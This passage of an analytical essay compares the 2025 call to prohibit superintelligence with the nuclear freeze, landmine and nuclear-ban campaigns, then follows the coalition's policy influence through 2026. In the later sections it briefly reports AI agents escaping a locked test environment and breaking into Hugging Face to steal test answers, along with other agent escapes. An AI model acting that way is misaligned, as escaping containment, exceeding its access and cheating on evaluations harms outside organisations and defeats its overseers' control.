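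Many arms-control specialists shared the aim but thought the freeze proposal too simple. Inspectors could verify a halt to large tests or missile deployments, but checking whether a factory was still making warheads would be much harder. A freeze would also prevent changes that made war less likely, such as replacing vulnerable missiles with ones that could survive an attack. Meyer quotes the columnist Russell Baker, who replied by mocking the strategists as a "secular priesthood" and saw no reason to trust them more than economists. Baker was right that their theories had produced absurdly large arsenals, but that did not solve the problem of verifying a halt to warhead production.

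The Catholic bishops of the United States showed that a religious body could address nuclear weapons with precision. They consulted theologians, weapons experts and current and former officials, and published drafts of their letter for criticism. The Reagan administration welcomed a draft that asked governments to "curb" new nuclear weapons, but in May 1983 the bishops changed the word back to "halt" and adopted the letter by 238 votes to 9. They also separated moral principles, such as the ban on deliberately killing civilians, which they considered binding on everyone, from their judgements about particular policies, on which Catholics could reasonably disagree. The 2025 statement, at thirty words, was too short to make such a distinction.

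The day after the bishops' vote, on 4 May 1983, the House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149. This was the campaign's greatest success in Congress, but amendments had made its demand vaguer by tying the freeze to later reductions in weapons, and both sides claimed victory. Three weeks later the House voted by 239 to 186 to release money for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads. Because the freeze resolution had no legal force, members could please the campaign and still fund the missile. With 435 seats in the House, at least 82 members must have voted for both.

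### Did the Freeze change Reagan's mind?

Ronald Reagan's officials at first talked about being able to "prevail" in a nuclear war. In April 1982 Reagan declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and he repeated the sentence with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985. Two years later the two men agreed to abolish a whole class of missiles. Meyer gives the movement some of the credit, arguing that its pressure led the administration to resume arms control and that this gave Gorbachev room for reforms that helped end the Cold War.

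Others explain the same events without the Freeze. Paul Lettow's history of Reagan's nuclear policy presents Reagan as a sincere abolitionist who had hated nuclear weapons for decades. Reagan also won 49 states in 1984 against Walter Mondale, who supported a freeze, so he can't have feared the movement much by then. Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985 probably mattered more than anything American campaigners did.

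Meyer looks for policy changes that are hard to explain without a movement, because he doesn't trust politicians' own accounts. Presidents rarely admit to giving in to protesters. The method is reasonable but works badly when a sincere president, a new Soviet leader and a mass campaign all pushed in the same direction. The best evidence for Meyer's view is that Reagan's language changed in 1982, when the movement was at its height and Gorbachev was not yet in power. But military spending kept rising, and NATO put its new missiles into Europe.

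The popular fear of nuclear war behind the Freeze campaign may also have helped to justify an expensive new weapons programme that the campaign's members hated. In March 1983 Reagan announced research on a missile shield meant to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Frances FitzGerald, who wrote a history of the project, traces the speech partly to his wish to answer the Freeze.

### A precise ban with a princess

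The landmine campaign was more varied than the Freeze and achieved a more precise result. Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992, and about a thousand had joined by 1997. The campaign brought together doctors, mine-clearers, churches, veterans and people who had lost limbs. In 1996 fifteen retired American commanders, including Norman Schwarzkopf, published an open letter that called a ban militarily responsible. They knew how mines helped an army and harmed its own soldiers, so their signatures carried more weight on that disputed question than Admiral Mullen's can on the control of AI.

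In January 1997 Diana, Princess of Wales, walked through a partly cleared minefield in Angola in a protective vest. A junior British defence minister called her a "loose cannon". She had no technical knowledge, but photographs of the walk made the obscure subject of landmines familiar almost everywhere. She died that August, the day before negotiators met in Oslo to finish the treaty banning anti-personnel mines.

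The negotiators had deliberately avoided the usual United Nations talks. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) explains that those talks needed every state's agreement, so the heaviest users of mines could block a ban. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in fourteen months to sign a finished text, and 122 countries signed in December 1997. They promised "never under any circumstances" to use, make, keep or transfer anti-personnel mines, to destroy their stocks within four years and to clear their minefields within ten.

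The treaty text stayed strict as it became popular, perhaps partly because of the slogan "no exceptions." The United States asked for an exception for Korea and a long delay, the other governments refused, and the Americans left the talks. A less strict treaty might have attracted more powerful countries.

The strict version of the landmine ban worked well for a long time. According to Global Rift, 94 countries have finished destroying their stocks of more than 55 million mines in total, and even the major powers outside the treaty mostly avoided the weapon. Abramson (2026) notes in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* that the United States used such mines only once after the treaty, in Afghanistan in 2002. MAG, a mine-clearing charity, credits the treaty with inspiring the 2008 ban on cluster munitions.

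Then countries that felt threatened began to leave the treaty. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in 2025, and all five were out by February 2026. Abramson calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Ukraine announced it was suspending the treaty during its war with Russia, though the treaty does not allow that. The United States loosened its rules on mines. Public outcry had little effect. Human Rights Watch's *landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) mentions a petition against the withdrawals from at least 80,000 Europeans. The organisation's *Landmines* (2026) reports that at least 6,929 people were killed or injured in 2025, the highest total since 2020.

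*Från umbärlig till nödvändig?*, a study of the Finnish case by the Swedish defence research agency FOI, found several causes, including political changes in Finland and the United States, but above all a new view of Russian strategy after the invasion of Ukraine. Finland had followed the norm as long as it thought it could defend itself without mines. When that changed, mines were still known to harm civilians.

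Governments could make the same calculation about rules on AI. Zaghloul (2026), in *Finland’s Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push*, notes that news of Finland's plan to buy a million mines came nine days before its president, Alexander Stubb, co-hosted a meeting with leaders from 29 countries on keeping advanced AI under human control. Stubb had defended leaving the mine treaty by pointing out that Russia never joined it. A government could use the same argument to leave an agreement on superintelligence if a rival stayed out.

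### A nuclear ban without nuclear states

The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) copied the landmine campaign's method. It based its case on the harm nuclear weapons do to people and worked with friendly governments without waiting for the nuclear powers. In July 2017, 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Beatrice Fihn, who signed the 2025 statement, led ICAN at the time.

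The nuclear ban treaty has gained members fairly steadily. Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Ban Treaty Crosses Majority Threshold* (2025) reported that more than half of the world's states had signed or joined it by September 2025. When its first review conference opened in November 2026, allAfrica (2026) counted 75 full parties and 26 further signatories. No nuclear-armed state is among them. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* shows how a count of countries can mislead. It reports that 73 per cent of Asian states support the treaty, but China, India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan all oppose it, as do Japan and South Korea, which rely on American protection.

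About 38 per cent of the world's states are now full parties to the treaty, more than the third that Finnemore and Sikkink associate with a tipping point. They added that it also matters which states accept a norm, and there is no sign of a cascade among the governments that have nuclear weapons to give up.

The treaty's prohibitions are clear, but the Arms Control Association's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons At A Glance* notes that the treaty does not name the "competent international authority" that would verify a country's disarmament. The negotiators could accept that gap because no nuclear-armed state was about to join. The superintelligence statement has a similar gap because it does not name anyone to judge whether its conditions have been met.

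Supporters and opponents disagree about the result. NTI's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* reports the objection that the treaty deepens divisions and could undermine the older Non-Proliferation Treaty. ICAN answers that France and China also opposed the older treaty but joined it decades later. However, the Non-Proliferation Treaty let France and China keep their weapons for the time being, which weakens the comparison.

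The members have meanwhile become better at the parts they control. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that they agreed at the review conference to set up a mechanism for helping victims of nuclear use and testing, though without long-term funding. According to *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026), they also condemned "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence". But the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February, and nothing has replaced it.

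### The nuclear taboo

The strongest case for popular movements concerns the "nuclear taboo", a rule that no treaty contains. Tannenwald defines it as a de facto prohibition on using nuclear weapons first, and considers it part of the reason nobody has used one in war since August 1945. The taboo is the belief that such use would be wrong, which is distinct from non-use itself. Non-use might have other causes, such as fear of retaliation.

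This belief was far from inevitable, since American leaders in the 1950s expected nuclear weapons to become ordinary. Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted in 1956 that the world would accept their use as soon as people could get hold of them. The United States resisted any ban on using them because it relied on threatening to use them. The norm against their use is therefore hard to reconcile with the view that powerful states create norms to suit themselves.

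Tannenwald describes four ways in which the taboo grew.

- **Pressure from society.** Protesters and international organisations made nuclear weapons a moral issue and raised the political cost of using them.
- **Power politics.** The Soviet Union campaigned against nuclear use when the United States had the advantage, and the Americans had to defend themselves in public.
- **Individual leaders.** Truman halted further atomic attacks the day after Nagasaki, because he found the thought of killing another 100,000 people "too horrible". He later gave civilians, not the armed forces, custody of the bombs.
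- **Habit.** Every year without nuclear use, for whatever reason, made the next use harder to justify.

She told SGI Quarterly that the first of the three main factors was a worldwide grassroots movement. Experts and diplomats also contributed. In 1945 the Franck committee compared the bomb with poison gas and hoped that public opinion would come to disapprove of it in the same way. In 1948 diplomats at the United Nations put atomic bombs, poison gas and germ weapons into a new category, weapons of mass destruction. Protesters made the idea politically important.

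Deterrence explains much of the restraint between the superpowers, so Tannenwald's argument is more persuasive where nobody could have retaliated. In a later book, Tannenwald (2007) examines four occasions when American leaders considered using nuclear weapons and finds that the taboo helped to dissuade them. She cannot test what they would have done without the taboo, and leaders who had practical reasons for restraint may have preferred to give moral ones. But officials' private complaints that public opinion constrained them are fairly good evidence that it did.

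### How deep does public aversion go?

If ordinary people created the nuclear taboo, they should be reluctant to break it. Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested this in *Atomic Aversion* (2013). They gave Americans an invented news story in which al-Qaeda was building a bomb in Syria and the president could destroy the laboratory with either nuclear or conventional weapons. Fewer than one in five preferred the nuclear strike when both options were equally likely to work, but about half did when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to work.

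Sagan and Valentino's *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017) tested a scenario with higher stakes. Iran had attacked an American ship, and a ground invasion to end the war would kill about 20,000 American soldiers. The alternative was a nuclear attack on an Iranian city that would kill 100,000 civilians. About 56 per cent of respondents preferred the nuclear attack. When the civilian deaths rose to two million, 48 per cent still did, and around 60 per cent said they would approve if the president ordered it.

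These results are evidence against the view that most Americans regard nuclear use as unthinkable. Respondents judged it largely by whether it worked and whose lives it saved. But the experiments don't entirely refute Tannenwald, who is mainly explaining the decisions of governments, which have to consider allies, generals and history as well as voters. Survey respondents also know that nobody will die because of their answers.

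*Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans' Support*, the antiwar group World BEYOND War's summary of another experiment, reports that vivid, specific descriptions of the harm made people less willing to support a strike. This fits the history of the test-ban campaign, which drew its strength from public concern about radioactive fallout in milk and children's teeth. The finding also suggests that public support for a norm fades unless someone keeps reminding people of its purpose.

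Opponents of superintelligence should worry about the polls for the same reason. Voters who agreed with the prohibition in February 2026 did not have to give up anything for it. Nobody has asked them to choose between the prohibition and a promised cure for dementia, or whether they would keep it if China might develop superintelligence first. If opinion on AI behaves like opinion on nuclear weapons, support would fall a good deal in a survey that included these trade-offs.

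### Where the comparison with superintelligence breaks down

No superintelligence has ever hurt anyone, whereas earlier movements could cite the victims of Hiroshima, the Japanese fishermen and the amputees who campaigned against mines. The Franck committee is the closest parallel in timing, since its members also wrote before the bomb was used, but their appeal failed. One encouraging exception is the 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind soldiers, which governments adopted before any army had widely used them. But those lasers offered little military advantage, so governments gave up almost nothing by banning them.

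Private companies are the main developers of advanced AI, whereas governments owned every nuclear weapon. This makes a ban easier in one respect, because a legislature can bind companies in its own country by ordinary law. Landmine campaigners also put pressure on businesses directly. In 1997 Human Rights Watch reported that 17 of the 47 American companies it had approached about parts for mines had agreed to stop supplying them. Those parts were a negligible amount of business for a firm like Motorola, but an AI company that exists to build superintelligence would be giving up its whole business plan.

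The threshold is also much less clear than it was for nuclear weapons or landmines. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, and either a person's step sets off a mine or it doesn't. A training run gives no such outward sign, and its result may not be obvious even to the people who carried it out. Tannenwald argues, though, that people had to create the sharp line between nuclear and conventional weapons and then defend it as nuclear bombs got smaller. Governments might do the same with a limit on computing power, although they would have to move it as programmers learned to do more with less computation.

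The nuclear taboo also restrains use but not possession. More than 12,000 nuclear warheads still exist, and the world has lived with them because warheads stay where their owners put them. An equivalent rule for AI would let companies build a superintelligence as long as they didn't use it for anything dangerous. Signatories who fear losing control think that restricting its use once it exists might be too late, so they are asking for a ban on development. Nuclear campaigners have never secured such a ban from any of the major nuclear powers.

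Finally, people expect enormous benefits from AI, whereas hardly anyone outside a defence ministry expected to gain personally from landmines or hydrogen bombs. Countries that gave up nuclear weapons could also keep their nuclear power stations. The benefits of superintelligence can't be separated so neatly from its dangers, because the ability to design medicines may come with the ability to design weapons. A prohibition would therefore require patients, investors and governments to give up things they want, while the landmine campaign mostly asked armies to give up a cheap weapon that many of their own generals disliked.

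## Has the coalition held together and changed anything since?

A year after the statement appeared, the coalition's best-known members were still signing documents and appearing at events together, but they were asking governments for different things. By then, American politics had moved much closer to their views. Most of that shift has more obvious causes than the statement, above all the speed of AI progress and a series of incidents in which AI agents escaped their makers' control.

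A norm is growing if other people repeat its demand, if those who break it feel they have to justify themselves, and if behaviour changes. The first test is the easiest to pass because repeating a demand takes almost no effort. Nobody has built a superintelligence yet, so for now the companies breaking this norm are those trying to build one.

Even when an event passes one of these tests, the statement may not have influenced it. A quotation from the statement or a link to it is good evidence of influence, but timing alone is very weak evidence.

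### One principle out of 33

In January 2026 the Future of Life Institute brought a larger coalition to New Orleans to ratify principles that its members had drafted in earlier workshops. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which the institute published that March, contains 33 principles. The third, "No Superintelligence Race", repeats the prohibition and both conditions almost word for word, but weakens "will be done" to "can be done". Other principles cover off-switches, monopolies, labels for AI-made content and addictive chatbots, and one states that no AI may become a legal person.

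The new supporters filled a gap, because the press release of October 2025 had named no trade unionists or schoolteachers. Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, lists the American Federation of Teachers, the technology institute of the AFL-CIO (the largest American union federation), the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. These organisations have members or lobbyists, so they are more useful to a nervous politician than another famous individual. At least eleven prominent signatories of the statement, including Bengio, Russell, Bannon, Beck, Rice, Moore and Kim, also appear on the list of endorsers that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026).

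The demand had spread on paper, but the endorsers agree only with "the spirit" of the 33 principles, so any of them can disown a principle that becomes awkward. The Project Liberty Institute, for example, added a note that some provisions on liability and competition needed more work. Hardin's release highlights the rules on personhood, labelling and criminal liability for executives, but does not mention the prohibition. Popularity may explain the omission, since the prohibition's 69 per cent support in the institute's own poll was the lowest for any principle in the published summary.

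The declaration probably did more to obscure the demand than to spread it. A teachers' union can endorse the whole list because of what chatbots do to children, and nobody is likely to ask it about superintelligence. The longer text does suit some of the original signatories better, though. The statement did not cover Joseph Gordon-Levitt's complaint about AI that grooms and addicts children, but several of the declaration's principles are devoted to it. The declaration is also weak evidence that the demand had spread, since the same institute organised both texts.

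### What the members ask for now

In May 2026 more than sixty of Donald Trump's allies signed a letter to him organised by Humans First, a conservative group that also endorsed the declaration. Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* names Steve Bannon and the activists Amy Kremer and Brendan Steinhauser among the signatories. They asked for mandatory testing and government approval of potentially dangerous models "before they are deployed", and compared AI with nuclear systems and aviation.

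Bannon told Axios that the letter "takes us next level". In one way it asked for less than the statement he had signed in October, because a company could still build a superintelligence as long as it kept the system in the laboratory. But the letter was addressed to somebody who could act on it, and an agency could run an approval scheme. The October statement probably did little to bring the letter about. Bannon had been warning his audience about job losses for more than a year, so he might well have signed it anyway.

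On 15 September 2026 Bannon and Senator Bernie Sanders appeared at the Pro-Human Assembly, an all-day event in Washington. The Future of Life Institute organised it, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026), so the event can fairly be traced to the people behind the statement. Stan (2026), in *Hit the brakes*, reported that both men called for stronger oversight, and that Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the next day. Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, saw the event as a sign that AI was disrupting traditional alliances. But the two men had another reason to get on, because both were already campaigning against data centres.

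The clearest case of another organisation repeating the demand is a pledge led by popular YouTube creators. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements", and the Center for AI Safety will deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. Below the pledge, the campaigners link to the 2025 statement and restate both of its conditions in plainer words. They attribute the statement to "hundreds of Nobel Prize winners, AI experts, and heads of state", which makes the signatories sound more eminent than they were. The institute had counted eight laureates by the end of October 2025, and Mary Robinson, who signed the statement, left the Irish presidency in 1997.

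Like the actors, the creators signed for a mix of reasons. One signed because AI models had escaped from a test and hacked a company, another to protect the environment, and a third to fight misinformation. Slowing the development of frontier AI would do little about misinformation, because existing models can already produce it in any quantity.

Some of the statement's central figures have also changed what they ask for. In September, Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, called on every country to immediately license AI systems both before development and before release, make executives criminally liable for serious harm, and shut companies that fail basic safety requirements out of its market. He also wanted a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, in particular recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors.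 Licensing could serve much of the purpose of the consensus condition, one system at a time, and Max Tegmark had already defended it in his debate with Dean Ball. But nothing on Aguirre's list requires public buy-in, so a regulator could license a superintelligence that most people did not want.

Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* reports that the AI Futures Project, the group of another signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, now wants an international deal to delay superintelligence until 2040. The group thinks people cannot hold it off permanently. A fixed date is much easier to check than a consensus, but the delay would end in 2040 whether or not scientists and the public were ready.

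### The insiders' alternative

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two outside companies. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test, and they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing.

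A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back an international effort to work out how the world could "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI takes over more of its own development. They did not ask any company to slow down, and they gave the public no say. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to "don't want a pause", but were worried about where the technology was going and wanted to be able to slow down later.

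On the first day, akrolsmir (2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) saved a copy of the list, which had 1,134 signatories, including 533 employees of Anthropic, 330 of OpenAI, 191 of Google and 62 of Meta. About a quarter signed anonymously, which suggests that some still thought speaking out was risky. Even so, this letter probably did more than the 2025 statement to create common knowledge inside the companies, because an engineer at Meta could now find dozens of colleagues on the list, including the chief scientist.

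The most surprising signer is Dean W. Ball, who had called the superintelligence statement silly and was by then OpenAI's head of strategic futures. He could sign without changing his mind because he had objected to a ban with no mechanism, and the employees were asking only for a mechanism. Leo Gao of OpenAI signed both texts and wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". The insiders also wanted different laws. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, signed in July and two months later endorsed a bill to ban superintelligence permanently.

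Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) attributes the letter to what the companies had seen in their own laboratories. In April Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos had found security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. In June the company disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of its code, and called for a way to coordinate a global pause. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) reports that Anthropic made this call because AI systems might soon be able to improve themselves without human oversight. The July breach followed, and Sam Altman said he had felt it "viscerally". He also said that OpenAI had helped with the wording of the employees' letter.

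Years of outside campaigning may have made the request easier to voice, but the insiders' stated reasons came from their own work. Politicians reacted to the same events. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, endorsed the letter within a week and cited the escapes at OpenAI and Anthropic in his office's *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). The 2025 statement had attracted few, if any, serving members of Congress.

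### A quotation and a ban

The clearest trace of the statement in Congress is the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in March 2026 to stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres. The bill's findings include the statement's prohibition and both conditions word for word. Sanders credits the demand to "artificial intelligence pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and other technology leaders", and leaves out the admiral, the evangelicals, Rice and Bannon, whom the institute had worked hard to recruit.

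The quotation also has no legal effect. Construction could resume once Congress had expressly ended the moratorium and passed laws to review AI products before release, protect workers, share the wealth, and keep data centres from raising electricity bills or harming the climate. None of those laws would have to prohibit superintelligence. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, the sponsors called the bill a "reasonable pause" for the safety of humanity, but a company could go on training models in the data centres it already had.

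The moratorium then gained support for reasons that have little to do with superintelligence. In July, Guggenheim (2026) reported in *AI’s Economic Reckoning* that the moratorium was "going mainstream" among House Democrats. That month, more than 200 economists and AI figures called for action on AI's social and economic effects. Daron Acemoğlu, who signed the superintelligence statement, told Guggenheim that AI was likely to displace 10 per cent of jobs within a decade.

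Sanders went much further in September with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. Sanders is an independent who sits with the Democrats, and his co-sponsor, Greg Casar, is a Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. No Republican joined them when they unveiled the bill, eight days after Sanders and Bannon had appeared at the same assembly. Cappelletti thought it was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Wu's *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (2026) reported that progressives also wanted the ban to be a priority for Democratic presidential candidates.

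The bill echoes the statement's demand to prohibit development, but drops both conditions for ending the prohibition. Sanders had quoted the statement six months earlier, so it may well have influenced him, but he and Casar give other reasons. In the announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, they cite the escapes at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and the companies' past promises to stop if their technology outran its safeguards. Common Dreams also presents the bill as a response to the security failures. State lawmakers who wrote three AI safety laws gave the same explanation for their new urgency that month. The New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) calls the incidents "a warning shot to us all".

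Coalition members also start to disagree over a permanent ban. Steinhauser's organisation, the Alliance for Secure AI, had endorsed the declaration and, with it, the spirit of a conditional prohibition. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), he said the sponsors deserved credit, but he wanted "a more measured approach". Casar seems to have noticed the difficulty. In November, Reason reported that his priority for the next Congress was a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, which is close to Aguirre's demand and addresses the danger that most worried the company employees.

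| Text | Main demand | Could a company still build a superintelligence? | Link to the 2025 statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | 33 principles, one of them the prohibition | Not until both conditions held | Same organiser, nearly the same words |
| Data centre bill, March 2026 | No new AI data centres until Congress passes safeguards | Yes, in existing data centres | Sanders quotes it |
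| Humans First letter, May 2026 | Testing and government approval before release | Yes, if it never released the system | Bannon signed both |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | Tools for slowing AI development | Yes | Leo Gao signed both |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | A permanent ban, and a pause on advanced AI | No | Sanders knew the statement but gave other reasons |
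| Aguirre's list, September 2026 | Licences before development and release | Only with a licence | Same organiser |
| Team Human pledge, autumn 2026 | A global slowdown by international agreement | It would depend on the agreement | Campaigners link to it and restate both conditions |

### The White House changes the word

When the statement came out, White House adviser Sriram Krishnan dismissed it as a "Stop AI" letter, and the administration has never accepted the statement's premise. Trump treats superintelligence as a race to win. He told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and rejected what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

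He also said he would call the whole technology "superintelligence", since the word "artificial" makes it "sound fake". A week later he signed an executive order telling federal agencies to use the new name, though the order does not change the legal definition of AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). The official American term "Super Intelligence" now covers even spam filters. This has made the campaigners' work harder, though Trump does not seem to have had them in mind. They wanted the word to carry a stigma, and the government now uses it as praise. A call to prohibit superintelligence may also sound like a call to prohibit AI, which is how Krishnan had already described the statement.

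On the same day as the order, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. These commitments fall short of the government power of approval that Bannon and his allies had asked for in May, and they set no limit on what the companies may build.

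Still, the administration had moved away from the light regulation it first favoured. It had made Anthropic suspend two models for several weeks in the summer and forced OpenAI to delay another. Axios attributes Washington's new role as a gatekeeper to the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos. The superintelligence statement from the previous October is a much less likely cause.

### The United Nations and Paris

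Other governments were more willing to talk about control. Aguirre reports that in the week of Trump's speech, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, and Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing". A UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling" and cited the attack on Hugging Face. Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the Security Council and asked for common testing standards.

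Aguirre mentions no leader who called for a prohibition on superintelligence, though he would have had good reason to mention one. The idea that people should keep control of AI is older and vaguer than the statement, and a government can accept it without restricting what its companies build.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web pointed out in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) that these commitments set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

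### The midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026 and will take control in January. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on AI, but mainly on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026). Voters also sided against data centres in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures that Political Wire reported on that month. Opponents of the data centres complained about bills, water use and air pollution.

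The Future of Life Institute headlined its reaction "The pro-human movement is winning". It had tried to help that movement with an advertising campaign worth up to $8 million, launched in early 2026 in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, which were all due to elect a senator that November. Transformer, whose publisher receives money from the institute, gave a more modest assessment in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026). It found that AI had decided few votes outside some local contests, but that campaign groups favouring AI safety had done well and the industry's had done badly.

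Strong legislation is now much more likely, but Trump can veto it, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both houses, so supporters of a ban would need many Republican votes. Bannon and Glenn Beck could be very useful in winning those votes, but since signing the statement Bannon has asked for testing and approval rather than a ban. A licensing law looks like the most that both wings of the coalition would fight for.

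### Have the companies changed course?

In early November 2025, about two weeks after the statement, OpenAI wrote in *AI progress and recommendations* that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them. This is close to the statement's consensus condition but differs in two major ways. It covers deployment rather than development, and it does not require a consensus of outside scientists. At the same time, Mustafa Suleyman announced that Microsoft would build a "humanist superintelligence" that stays within limits and serves people. He evidently thought the goal needed defending. But the timing has a commercial explanation, since Microsoft had just renegotiated its contract with OpenAI and was now free to pursue such systems alone.

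By the summer of 2026 such justifications were common. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" wrote that no laboratory could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". In September CBS News' *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon* contrasted company heads calling for a slowdown with a president who wanted to accelerate. By Finnemore and Sikkink's test, the employees' excuse is a sign that a norm exists. But the companies accept a milder norm. They agree that somebody should be able to slow the race, but they have not agreed that superintelligence should not be built without the public's permission. They were also blaming competition well before October 2025.

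The leading companies have changed their behaviour less than their language. OpenAI paused its model training after the July breach and shut down the unreleased research model involved. On 3 September, the day Sanders announced his ban, it released a new model, Astra, which its president, Greg Brockman, said might qualify as artificial general intelligence. Anthropic released a stronger version of its best public model on 9 November, the day of the Paris Call. None of the leading companies has renounced superintelligence as a goal.

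Some members of the coalition have gone to court. Public Citizen, a consumer group that endorsed the declaration, joined other nonprofits on 12 November in suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026). The nonprofits cite warnings from the companies' own leaders as evidence of the danger.
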